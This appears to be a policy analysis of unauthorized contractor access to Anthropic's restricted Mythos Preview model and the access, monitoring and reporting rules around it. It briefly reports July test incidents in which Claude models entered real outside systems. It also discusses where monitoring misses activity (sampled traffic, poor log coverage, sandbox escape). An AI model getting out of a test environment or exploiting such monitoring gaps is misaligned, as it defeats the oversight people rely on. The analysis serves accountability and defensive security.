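In its defence, Anthropic could say that the traffic looked ordinary. Tens of thousands of contractors were using the feedback platforms, some of them hired to make harmful requests, so a few people building websites would hardly stand out. Some abuse is also visible only across many requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary for security readers (2026), explains that Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days for this reason. Anthropic had seen people use compromised accounts or keys to attack the customers who owned them, and it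 caught several of these attacks only by looking beyond single requests.

This defence works against the complaint that Anthropic should have spotted suspicious content, but much less well against Olejnik's point about the limited rollout. Anthropic had decided which organizations could use Mythos Preview, and the contractors were acting "outside their assigned work", as The Next Web puts it, so somebody had a record of what they were supposed to be doing. A simple program could have compared each request with a list of approved accounts and raised an alarm at the first one from anyone else, whatever the request contained.

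Such a program would fail if the key belonged to an approved user. Every request would appear legitimate, and Anthropic would have had to notice an unusual location, hour or volume. It is unknown whose key the contractors obtained. Valid keys can hide misuse well. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, describes criminals who stole a victim's AI API keys from the victim's software vendors and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

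Missing records are a poorer excuse, because Anthropic had transcripts on the feedback platforms going back to May 2025. Companies sometimes agree not to keep any of their customers' data, which leaves them nothing to search. Anthropic has tried to deal with this problem for business customers. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse.

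The missing flags mean that Olejnik probably overestimated the monitoring Anthropic had in place, but Anthropic was responsible for that gap too. So the criticism largely stands, though less so if the key came from an approved user. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised a similar doubt about the July test incidents, which Anthropic found only through a retrospective review. He asked "are you sure you would notice?" in response to Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour by its models.

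### Other models

Bloomberg's source said that the group also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. In April, the source's word was the only support for this claim, and HackRead noted the lack of confirmed evidence.

The August account makes it more plausible, because the contractors used more than one model and the route was open before Mythos Preview became reachable through it. However, The Next Web does not name the other models, and they could all have been ones that anyone could buy. A contractor might have used the route to avoid paying for them.

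The stronger claim, that the group also had access to other unreleased models, is plausible. Companies hire contractors to test models before release, so a vendor environment is a likely place to find them. If the group found Mythos Preview by guessing from Anthropic's naming habits, it could have found other models the same way. But the members belonged to a forum devoted to news about unreleased models, so they may have had a reason to exaggerate how many they could use. Screenshots and a demonstration of Mythos Preview also don't prove access to other models.

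Anthropic should have been able to establish fairly easily which models the key was used for, because each request normally specifies its model. Access by any other method would be harder to find. If a member had a separate login for another model, cancelling this key would have left that login working, and a search for the key would not have found it.

### Other vendors and other intruders

Anthropic referred to data-labelling "vendors", which suggests contractors at more than one firm were involved. No published account names any of them. It is also unclear where the flaw was. Anthropic would have had to ask its other vendors to check their software if the flaw was in one vendor's, but a single repair would have protected every vendor if it was in a platform Anthropic runs for all of them.

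Fixing the flaw cannot show who had already used it. To find out, Anthropic would need to look for every key obtained this way, including those obtained by people who never talked to a journalist. The Next Web's account does not mention the result of such a search. Pia Hüsch, a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told Hart that Anthropic would probably search its supply chain for gaps. She also said that a wide range of actors would want a model like this, some of them very well funded.

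David Lindner of Contrast Security made the same inference as Gruber, telling Fortune that the model had "already been breached by China". No public evidence supports this claim. Anthropic wrote in its September threat report that it had not observed any attempts to distill Mythos Preview. Distillation here means a large, covert campaign to collect a model's answers and train another model on them. Anthropic had found seven more Chinese labs doing this to its generally available models.

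That is useful evidence against large-scale copying. The biggest copying campaign Anthropic found, by Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, which would be hard to overlook on a model with so few users. The same evidence is much weaker against spying by someone who wanted a few exploits. That person could send fewer requests than the Discord group, which Anthropic missed for two weeks.

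In discussing the biological filters, Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

### What "no evidence" is worth

In April, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor environment. That statement is more reassuring if a search was likely to find such evidence. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic.

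Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the activity spread. Suppose also that logs cover 60% of the places where it could have happened, and that reviewers recognize 90% of the bad activity in them. The search would then find 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, of any real spread and miss 46%. If reviewers also never raise a false alarm, they will always report no evidence when nothing spread.

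The probability that the activity spread and the search missed it is 0.30 × 0.46 = 0.138, and the probability that it never spread is 0.70. Either would lead to a report of no evidence, so the chance that it spread, given such a report, is 0.138 ÷ (0.138 + 0.70), or about 16%. The observer's suspicion should therefore fall by only about half from the original 30%.

| Share of activity in the logs | Share of logged activity that reviewers catch | Chance of missing it | Suspicion after "no evidence" (from 30%) |
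|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 73% | 24% |
| 60% | 90% | 46% | 16% |
| 60% | 100% | 40% | 15% |
| 95% | 90% | 14.5% | 6% |

Perfect reviewers would barely improve on the original result, because they cannot find activity that was never logged, but better log coverage would help a great deal. The first row also matters because intruders trying to avoid notice may prefer places with poor logs, in which case the logs would cover less of their activity than of everyone else's.

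Intruders who do more leave more traces, but this helps less when all the traces depend on the same logs. If an intruder takes three bad actions, each with an independent 46% chance of going unnoticed, the chance of missing all three is about 10%, and finding nothing lowers the observer's suspicion to 4%. But if all three took place on one machine, which either keeps logs or doesn't, the suspicion stays at about 15%. Activity inside a single vendor's systems would be more like the second case.

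Anthropic made its April finding within hours or days of learning about the access, when its investigation had probably covered the least. By August it had searched for months, and its conclusions were firmer. According to The Next Web, nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached the core networks. The conclusion about weights doesn't depend on logs alone, because an API key can't be used to download a model. No similar technical limit applies to what the contractors asked Mythos Preview to produce, so that can be checked only against the records.

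### Anthropic's later documents

The Risk Report may describe the incident so briefly because its core list of risks leaves out cyber risks, an omission Mowshowitz found odd. The list covers AI systems acting on their own, the automation of AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. As a result, The Next Web's summary mentions that Mythos Preview was running without biological filters but does not mention its skill at writing exploits, the risk for which Anthropic had restricted the model.

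The incident does not seem to have caused the main change in Anthropic's risk assessment either. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes its tests of those models, Anthropic explains that it raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The April incident involved people gaining unauthorized access to a model that, as far as anyone has reported, behaved normally.

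Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 to sell shares. A company has to tell investors about risks that could materially affect its business, and two weeks of use by a few contractors, with no weights or customer data lost, might not qualify. The general warnings about misuse that Nolan quoted from the filing add nothing to the findings on the April access.

The September threat report covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but it does not appear to include the Discord group's access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that none of the report's cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, "with the exception of one illicit distillation case". That exception appears to be an unrelated attempt by Zhipu, a Chinese AI company also known as Z.ai, to extract the cybersecurity skills of Fable, the model Anthropic sells to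 the public. Zhipu gave up when Anthropic's safeguards degraded the attack. Its staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model, which they thought had weaker protection.

Anthropic could have confirmed every detail of the April access and still left it out of the report, so the omission does not show that nobody used Mythos Preview without permission. The report included only the cases Anthropic considered most notable and novel, and it defined its subject as attempts to use Claude for malicious activity. People who got past an access restriction to build websites broke the rules, but they may not count as "threat actors" in that sense.

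In the threat report's section on cyber operations, Anthropic says more broadly that it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. If this covers Mythos Preview and the vendor environment, it supports the group's claim to have avoided attacks. But Anthropic does not specify which traffic it searched. It also credits the safeguards on these models with greatly reducing their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks, and at least one set of safeguards had been off on the feedback platforms until April.

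## Changes to partner and contractor access

Anthropic closed the contractors' route on the day it learned of it, but that fix does not protect against other leaked keys or borrowed logins. Access controls determine whether someone with such a credential can reach a restricted model. Anthropic has published many new access rules since June, but almost all of them apply to Glasswing partners and paying customers, while the April access came through vendors.

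### Controls that fit the reported route

Bloomberg reported that the users reached the model by guessing an address, while Anthropic said they used an API key obtained through a flaw. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the flaw was in a data collection platform. In both accounts, people with some authorized access to the vendors' systems used a model outside their assigned work.

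Approving access separately for each model fits this problem best. A request to a hosted model carries a credential and normally names the model, so the server can check a list and refuse the request if nobody has approved that credential for that model. In Bloomberg's version, the group would have guessed the right address and received an error message. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* quotes Shane Fry, chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, who said the users got in "reportedly by just changing a model name". Fry was relying on press reports, so his comment is not further evidence of how they got in, but a per-model check would prevent that method. The check would also work in Anthropic's version, unless the key belonged to an account that already had permission for Mythos Preview.

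Individual approval causes some delay, because a contractor who moves to a new model can't start until an approver acts. Approving whole projects at once shortens the delay but gives access to everyone on the project, including people who never needed the model.

Least privilege, the principle that each person gets only the access their job needs, also applies to what someone can do with a model they are allowed to use. The Next Web reports that the vast majority of the roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's human feedback platforms could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers. A worker who can only rate answers to other people's questions can't ask the model for an exploit. Red-teamers do need open-ended conversations, so a vendor would have to sort its jobs by what each one requires. Raters would also lose the ability to ask follow-up questions when they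 noticed something odd.

Individual accounts would have prevented less. In Bloomberg's version of events, the contractor apparently already had a working login, and giving everyone their own would not have changed what that login could access. Individual accounts help investigators tell users apart after an incident. With tens of thousands of short-term workers, the expense is mostly administrative.

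Device or network checks would have helped if the group was sharing a credential. With these checks, the server accepts requests only from registered computers or approved networks, so a key posted in a Discord channel wouldn't work on anyone else's computer. The checks can't stop a contractor from entering friends' requests on a work laptop. They are also expensive for this kind of labour because many people who rate AI answers work from home on their own computers, so the vendor would have to supply computers or manage the workers' own.

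Prompt removal of leavers means closing an account on the day its owner's job or project ends. It would have stopped the April access only if the contractor had already left, and the reports describe someone who still worked for the vendor. It takes little effort, though Anthropic depends on the vendor to report departures. Credentials that expire automatically are useful when an account isn't closed on time. If the April key had lasted seven days, the contractors would have needed a second one to keep using Mythos Preview for two weeks, and using the flaw again would have created another chance to catch them.

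Alerts on unusual use can catch someone misusing a valid credential, for example when one key sends requests from several countries, but somebody has to review the alerts. Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal traffic gives an idea of the workload. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a pipeline that filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers. The least-watched category of traffic is sampled at 0.02%, so a group that sent 5,000 requests could expect one to be sampled. Those monitors look for misbehaving models, which makes them poorly suited to detecting misused credentials. Checking accounts against permissions would need no sampling.

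Anthropic could have imposed several of these controls without much help from its vendors. If it operates the servers that run the model, it can check which model each request is for, which network it comes from and how old its key is. But it needs the vendors' staff records to give each worker an account and to close the accounts of those who leave.

Anthropic also knew the techniques for restricting access. The August Risk Report lists ten controls that protect model weights, including hardware security keys, device authorization, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts and the rejection of privileged operations from unapproved locations. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders can't tell how completely each one works. But the list shows that Anthropic used layered technical checks to guard against copying of the model, while a contractor could use the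 same model with a single key.

### What the Responsible Scaling Policy required in April

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic lists version 3.1 as effective from April 2 and version 3.2 from April 29, so version 3.1 was in force when Mythos Preview launched and when Bloomberg published its story.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has no rule about how vendors' workers reach a model. Its closest commitment covers models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promised to maintain its existing protections, including "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". The contractors on the feedback platforms were in practice exempt from the biological filters, but only because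 of a wrong setting, and nobody had decided to trust them. Outside vendors had vetted them, and The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that many vendors' screening could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors", its label for the less capable kind of would-be weapon maker. The platforms therefore appear not to have met the commitment.

The policy was much weaker on cyberattacks, the danger that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. It set no threshold for them, so Anthropic chose to limit the model to Glasswing without a threshold requiring it to. The policy also set no standard for how well that limit had to work.

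Version 3.1 does mention contractors, in a recommendation to the whole industry that once AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers should restrict the ability of employees and contractors, including the chief executive, to get round the rules on use. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. The policy also requires its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, to review major contracts for consistency with it. A data-labelling contract might count as major, but the policy sets no standard for vendor access that the officer could compare it with.

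An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, was more explicit and set separate standards for deployment and for protecting model weights. Under the deployment standard, Anthropic could give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards only if other controls offered equivalent assurance. The suggested controls were vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response plans. Anthropic also had to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. The security standard covered attempts to steal weights, including by ordinary insiders with no access to the systems that process them. Contractors arguably fit that description, but the standard addressed the risk that they would steal the model, not that they would use it without authorization.

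Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised only to keep assessing cyber operations and, as part of that assessment, to consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments". Project Glasswing was roughly this kind of phased deployment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy originally committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required protections in place, and describes the February rewrite as substantial.

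The biological filters were already off on the feedback platforms while version 2.2 and its clause on third-party environments were in force, and nobody noticed for about nine months. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A more explicit rule would have helped only if somebody had thought to apply it to the vendors, so it would be too simple to blame the rewrite for the unauthorized access in April.

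### Changes since April

Anthropic has not attributed any of the published access rules described below to the unauthorized access in April. The rules came later, but that does not show that the incident caused them.

In April, Anthropic's biological filters began running on the feedback platforms, the documented change most closely related to its vendors. In a footnote to the Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that before that month a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The investigation of the contractors may have led staff to the faulty setting, since both problems were on the same platforms and came to light in the same month, but The Next Web reports no such connection. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic also changed its vendors' contracts, how they screen workers or which models each worker can reach.

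#### The June expansion of Glasswing

On June 2, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending the programme from about 50 organizations to about 200. The roughly 150 new organizations came from more than 15 countries and from industries that had little representation before, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) applies this condition to every member, but Anthropic's announcement mentions it only for the new organizations.

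Anthropic did not publish the requirements either. They could be anything from a questionnaire to an outside audit, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection they add. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic also declined to name the new members, although people familiar with the matter said the European Union's cybersecurity body would be among them.

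Anthropic justified the expansion by the damage an attack on these organizations could do. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It called many of the new Glasswing partners "vendors", meaning companies and non-profits whose code others rely on. The requirements did not apply to the firms that label data for Anthropic.

#### Mythos 5 and data retention

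In June, Anthropic released Mythos Preview's successor, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted partners. The release was interrupted when the US government imposed export controls. From June 9, Anthropic also required prompts and answers for all models of this class to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*, 2026). This mainly affected organizations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep no data, since it already retained data from ordinary consumer accounts.

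Anthropic wanted to catch misuse spread over many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, where an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. By default, no employee can read the retained conversations. A few approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

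Retention would help Anthropic investigate a partner whose login had leaked, but it would have made little difference in April, because Anthropic already had the transcripts from the feedback platforms.

#### Mythos without direct access

On August 21 Anthropic widened access in a different way, by letting business customers run Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and returns a list of vulnerabilities with suggested fixes. Customers never write prompts for the model or see its raw output. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can talk to a model directly and steer it. It was also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way.

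A stolen Claude Security login is far less useful to an attacker than the April key was, because it opens a tool with only one function. It could still expose a list of unpatched flaws in a company's code, which would help anyone who wants to attack that company. Limiting access to a single-function tool can't protect the vendor environment, because contractors there are paid to talk to models.

#### The August 31 security changes

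Ten days later Anthropic described its response to the July test incidents, in which Claude models entered real outside systems. It had asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to several practices. Tests should run by default in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet connection except to the model's own API. Testers should check the sandbox before every evaluation, state in each prompt what the model may and may not touch, and use a monitor that ends the test and alerts a person if the model goes beyond those limits.

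These practices are the only new published rules that bind outside companies working for Anthropic. They are meant to keep a model from getting out of a test, not to prevent the kind of unauthorized access that people gained in April. One rule is slightly relevant to that access because it says testers should keep API keys outside the sandbox. This makes the keys harder for a model to take, but the people running the test may still be able to take them. The practices also don't cover data labelling, which is the work the contractors' employers did.

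Anthropic promised companion practices for partners with Mythos 5, which ran without cyber safeguards, and said it would share more soon.

The same post describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Anthropic said it did this because Mythos was a likely target for well-funded attackers, the company's use of AI agents had outgrown its monitoring, and its infrastructure was expanding quickly.

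Anthropic described this major effort as proactive. It apparently started before Bloomberg's story, and possibly before the tip about the contractors, so it may not have been a response to the Discord group, though its timing could suggest that. The work focused on Anthropic's internal systems, and reducing the number of accounts with access to weights would not have stopped someone who reached the model with an API key.

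#### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Many regulated companies disliked the 30-day rule, and in September Anthropic offered them an alternative. Under the system described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a customer can store the retained data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated monitors scan a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, including stolen or leaked credentials, and send warnings to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to read the data, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to assign staff to handle the alerts.

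Anthropic's stated reasons were privacy and misuse, including the theft of business customers' credentials. The April incident was similar, and a monitor that detects leaked credentials might have exposed the group sooner. But the system is optional for customers, and Anthropic did not mention its vendors or Mythos Preview when announcing it.

Anthropic also loosened a control in the short term by letting eligible customers use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention until the system is ready. Their use therefore lacks the monitoring across requests that Anthropic had called necessary in June. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still described the system as unavailable and reported a similar exception for some users of Mythos 5.2.

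#### The rules for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

The most detailed rules date from October 6, when Anthropic reorganized its scheme for reducing safeguards for security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers. They originally covered Mythos 5.1 and less capable models, and have also covered Mythos 5.2 since November.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Approved users | Security conditions | Target for a decision |
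|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | No default limit | A second proof of identity at login; API keys replaced at least weekly | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized attacks on an organization's systems, exploit development | 75 | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks, weekly key replacement | Two weeks, currently longer |
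| Specialized | Authorized attacks on power grids and other critical systems | 25 | All the Red Team conditions, single sign-on, malware protection on managed devices | None; reviews involve the US government |

These changes include many of the controls that would have helped in April. Administrators assign access to a particular workspace in Anthropic's developer console and should add only the people who need it. For the two higher tiers, they must also turn off all API keys in that workspace. From December 15, the Defense tier will also stop accepting long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends replacing them with workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity to a trusted service and receives a short-lived credential, so there is no lasting key to copy.

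Individuals can also apply, but only for the Defense tier. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid account may now get a version of Mythos, which in April was available to about 50 organizations. Anthropic now also sets the model's cyber safeguards according to the tier, which adds a second barrier. In principle, the model would block exploit development even for someone who stole a researcher's Defense login.

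Anthropic presents the programme as a way for verified professionals to work with fewer interruptions, and the conditions as requirements for admission. The conditions bind the organizations and individuals who apply. Anthropic may well hold its own vendors to the same conditions, but it has not published a rule requiring this.

### Was a leak bound to happen?

David Lindner argued that a leak was to be expected with so many people having access, and simple probability partly supports him. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of leaking access over some period, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The following figures are illustrative, because nobody has published a headcount for Glasswing or a measured leak rate.

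| People with access | Chance of a leak if each person's risk is 1 in 10,000 | If it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 (one Red Team organization at its limit) | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 3,000 (a guess for Glasswing at launch) | 26% | 3% |
| 12,000 (the same guess after a fourfold expansion) | 70% | 11% |
| 50,000 (Anthropic's human feedback platforms) | 99% | 39% |

Lindner's argument therefore applies best to the vendors, though he was not discussing them. The feedback platforms probably had many more users than Glasswing, and outside firms had vetted those users. Not all 50,000 could necessarily have reached Mythos Preview, but any who could exploit the flaw might have reached it.

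The formula also treats each person's risk as fixed, which makes a leak look harder to avoid than it is. In the table, cutting that risk tenfold more than offsets a fourfold expansion. Device checks and short-lived keys reduce the risk from honest people who lose credentials and, to some extent, from dishonest people who share them. The formula also assumes that people leak independently, which makes a leak look less likely than it is. One flaw in a shared platform exposes the model to everyone on it, so the outcome depends on whether a single curious person finds the flaw.

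Lindner's point is a good reason to expect a leak, but it doesn't justify two weeks of unnoticed use, which was avoidable. A company that expects credentials to leak should design its systems so that a leaked credential gives little access and soon stops working.

### Policy and architecture

Ram Varadarajan complained to SiliconANGLE that access controls are a matter of policy, not architecture, meaning that they rely on people to follow rules instead of making the rules technically impossible, or at least difficult, to break. This is a roughly accurate description of what happened in April. The contractors could use Mythos Preview outside their assigned work because the system did not effectively restrict them to it. The claim is wrong if taken literally, since a server that checks every request against a list of approved accounts is an access control and part of the architecture.

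Anthropic's later changes fare differently on the same test. Claude Security comes closest to what Varadarajan wanted, because it gives customers no prompt box to misuse. The Cyber Verification Program relies partly on trust, since an organization only has to "attest" that it runs background checks and controls its devices. Anthropic is largely taking its word on those conditions, but others are enforced automatically. Anthropic's console keeps a workspace inactive until its key settings comply, and if an organization in one of the higher tiers exceeds its user limit, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. The practices for outside testers are commitments that Anthropic asked for, though a properly sealed sandbox would count as architecture once a tester had built it. The June requirements for Glasswing can't be classified because they are secret.

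The weakness in Varadarajan's preference for architecture is that technical controls also fail. The contractors got their key through a software flaw, and one wrong setting turned off the biological filters. Technical controls therefore still depend on a policy of regular testing.

### The value of wider access

Tighter restrictions would also have had drawbacks. According to Anthropic, Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. The company expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would eventually need advanced tools to defend themselves. If its timing was right, a water utility that waited a year for access might get it after attackers already had a similar model.

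The case for adding partners is strongest for organizations that can fix the flaws they find. Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them, so 150 more groups that only searched for flaws would mostly add to the backlog. Many of the new partners maintain their own widely used code and can fix it themselves. Partners were also using the model to write patches and to check software before release, which reduces the backlog.

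Strict vetting also slows some defenders. A penetration-testing firm may now wait more than two weeks for Red Team access, while a criminal with a stolen key bypasses the vetting. It is reasonable to ask whether each condition is worth the delay.

But none of this was at risk in the vendor environment, because the contractors who accessed Mythos Preview were not using it for defensive work.

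## Telling partners, government users and Congress

After closing the contractors' route, Anthropic had to decide whom to tell about the unauthorized access. No notice to a Glasswing partner or federal agency is public. Anthropic could have sent notices privately, and it already had contacts at most of the organizations that had reason to want one. A bulletin issued by a California state agency on April 28 is the best evidence that Anthropic told anyone more than it told the press.

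### Who had a reason to be told

An outsider with Mythos Preview could look for unpatched flaws in Glasswing partners' software, so a partner that knew about the Discord group might have fixed its worst flaws sooner. Partners might also have wanted to know whether the group could see their requests to the model. Anthropic partly answered that question in its press statement, which said it had so far found no effect on its own systems.

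The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, was also using the model, according to two people quoted in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), published two days before Bloomberg's story. The Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had moved in February to cut Anthropic off after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and had called the company a "supply chain risk". One of the two sources said the NSA was among the organizations with access that Anthropic had not named. If so, the NSA had the same reasons as other partners to want a warning, and would also have wanted to know whether a foreign intelligence service had used the contractors' route. British intelligence had access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

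The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government, was reportedly testing Mythos Preview too. Anthropic could have warned CAISI through their existing partnership for testing models before release.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services, did not have access to the model. Axios reported this in *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) on the same day as Bloomberg's report. Anthropic had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on the model's capabilities earlier in April. CISA arguably had more use for a warning than some of the model's users, because security teams at essential services look to it for news of threats. Tech Brew worried that other groups might have extracted dangerous knowledge from the model before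 the relevant agencies could check that everything was secure.

The Treasury was still negotiating for access. On April 17, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to discuss government use of Mythos and the company's security practices. The Discord group says it had been using the model for ten days by then. Anthropic has not published the date of the tip that alerted it. If the tip came before the meeting, Anthropic could have mentioned the problem there; otherwise, Amodei was discussing the company's security without knowing about a current failure.

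### The California bulletin

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), a state agency that shares warnings about cyber threats, addressed the unauthorized access in *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin for public bodies in the state. Citing press reports, Cal-CSIC wrote that three people had gained access to the model. It added that Anthropic said it had revoked the access and "reports no other access control concerns".

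Neither assurance appears in the statement Anthropic gave journalists a week earlier. If Cal-CSIC paraphrased the company accurately, Anthropic had acknowledged to somebody by April 28 that the access occurred, because saying it had revoked access implies that someone had it. That would be almost four months before its Risk Report described what was very probably the same incident.

How Cal-CSIC learned this is unclear. Anthropic may have told the state directly, or it may have privately briefed the security company Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing launch partner, which then passed the assurances on. The bulletin lists Palo Alto Networks among its sources, for "incident reporting and analysis" on Mythos, but nothing public confirms that the assurances came through the company.

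The bulletin is slightly careless, which is a reason not to rely on its exact wording. It gives the release date of Mythos Preview as April 14, which is a week too late. It also says Glasswing restricts the model to partner and vendor environments "with strong access controls", but soon afterwards reports that those controls had failed.

The second assurance may also have made readers too confident. In April Anthropic began running its biological filters on the contractors' platforms, where they had been off for eleven months. The wrong setting was not strictly an access control failure, and Anthropic may not have found it by April 28. But an official who read that there were no other concerns would probably have wanted to know about it.

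### What California's law required

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of the largest AI models to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. If the April access qualified and Anthropic discovered it by April 21, a report would have been due by May 6.

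The law defines a critical safety incident in four ways, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The April access, as reported, does not fit any of them.

| What counts under SB 53 | The April access as reported |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, if this "results in death or bodily injury" | The group sent requests to the model and received answers. Anthropic says nobody took the weights, and there are no reports of injuries. |
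| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No harm reported. The law sets the level at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. |
| Loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury" | The model did what its users asked, as far as anyone has reported. |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | People got around the controls, with no reported deception by the model. |

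The group used Mythos Preview without permission but never received its weights, so it did not access the weights in the ordinary sense. Even theft of the weights would be reportable under the first definition only if somebody was hurt.

SB 53 would probably not have applied to much worse outcomes either, because it barely covers the danger that led Anthropic to restrict the model. If a member of the group had used an exploit from Mythos Preview to shut down a hospital, and a patient had died, the weights would still have been on Anthropic's servers, so the first definition would not apply. The second requires far more deaths or damage. For cyberattacks, it also requires the model to act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", but a person would have directed this attack.

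SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new model, but giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate a model does not count as deployment. That exception would normally cover access through the contractors' platforms to rate a model's answers for use in training.

Anthropic could still report the access voluntarily. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center has a confidential online portal where developers and the public can make such reports, and the April bulletin links to it. The center is part of the same emergency services office, Cal OES, so a voluntary report may be a source of the bulletin's assurances. The link alone is weak evidence that Anthropic made a report, since it appears among other resources for reporting threats.

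Outsiders could not easily check, because reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law and the summaries that the office must produce each year from January 2027 will be anonymized. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stresses that telling the state about an incident is different from telling the public. It contrasts this with California's data breach rules, which require hacked companies to disclose breaches.

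State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law was strong but that the work was not finished. The law requires a yearly review, starting by January 2027, of which models and developers count as "frontier". The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a broader test. Developers sign it voluntarily to show how they will meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the European Commission's AI Office, told a parliamentary committee on May 6 that Anthropic is a signatory, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for "a serious cybersecurity breach", ten for a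 death and 15 for other serious harm.

Only the cybersecurity category could plausibly cover the April access. It includes the exfiltration of model weights, which the code defines as accessing the weights or related files in secure storage, or moving them out of it. The group's use of the model does not meet that definition.

The category is open-ended, though, so theft of weights is only one example of a serious breach. Someone could argue that obtaining an API key through a flaw and using a restricted model for two weeks is another. The main objection is that the duty to report applies when a model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to the breach, whereas in April a breach led to the use of a model. That objection isn't decisive, because the code lists theft of weights, which people can commit without any help from the model. The argument then depends on whether the breach was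 "serious", a word the code's glossary does not define, and two weeks of building websites would be weak evidence that it was.

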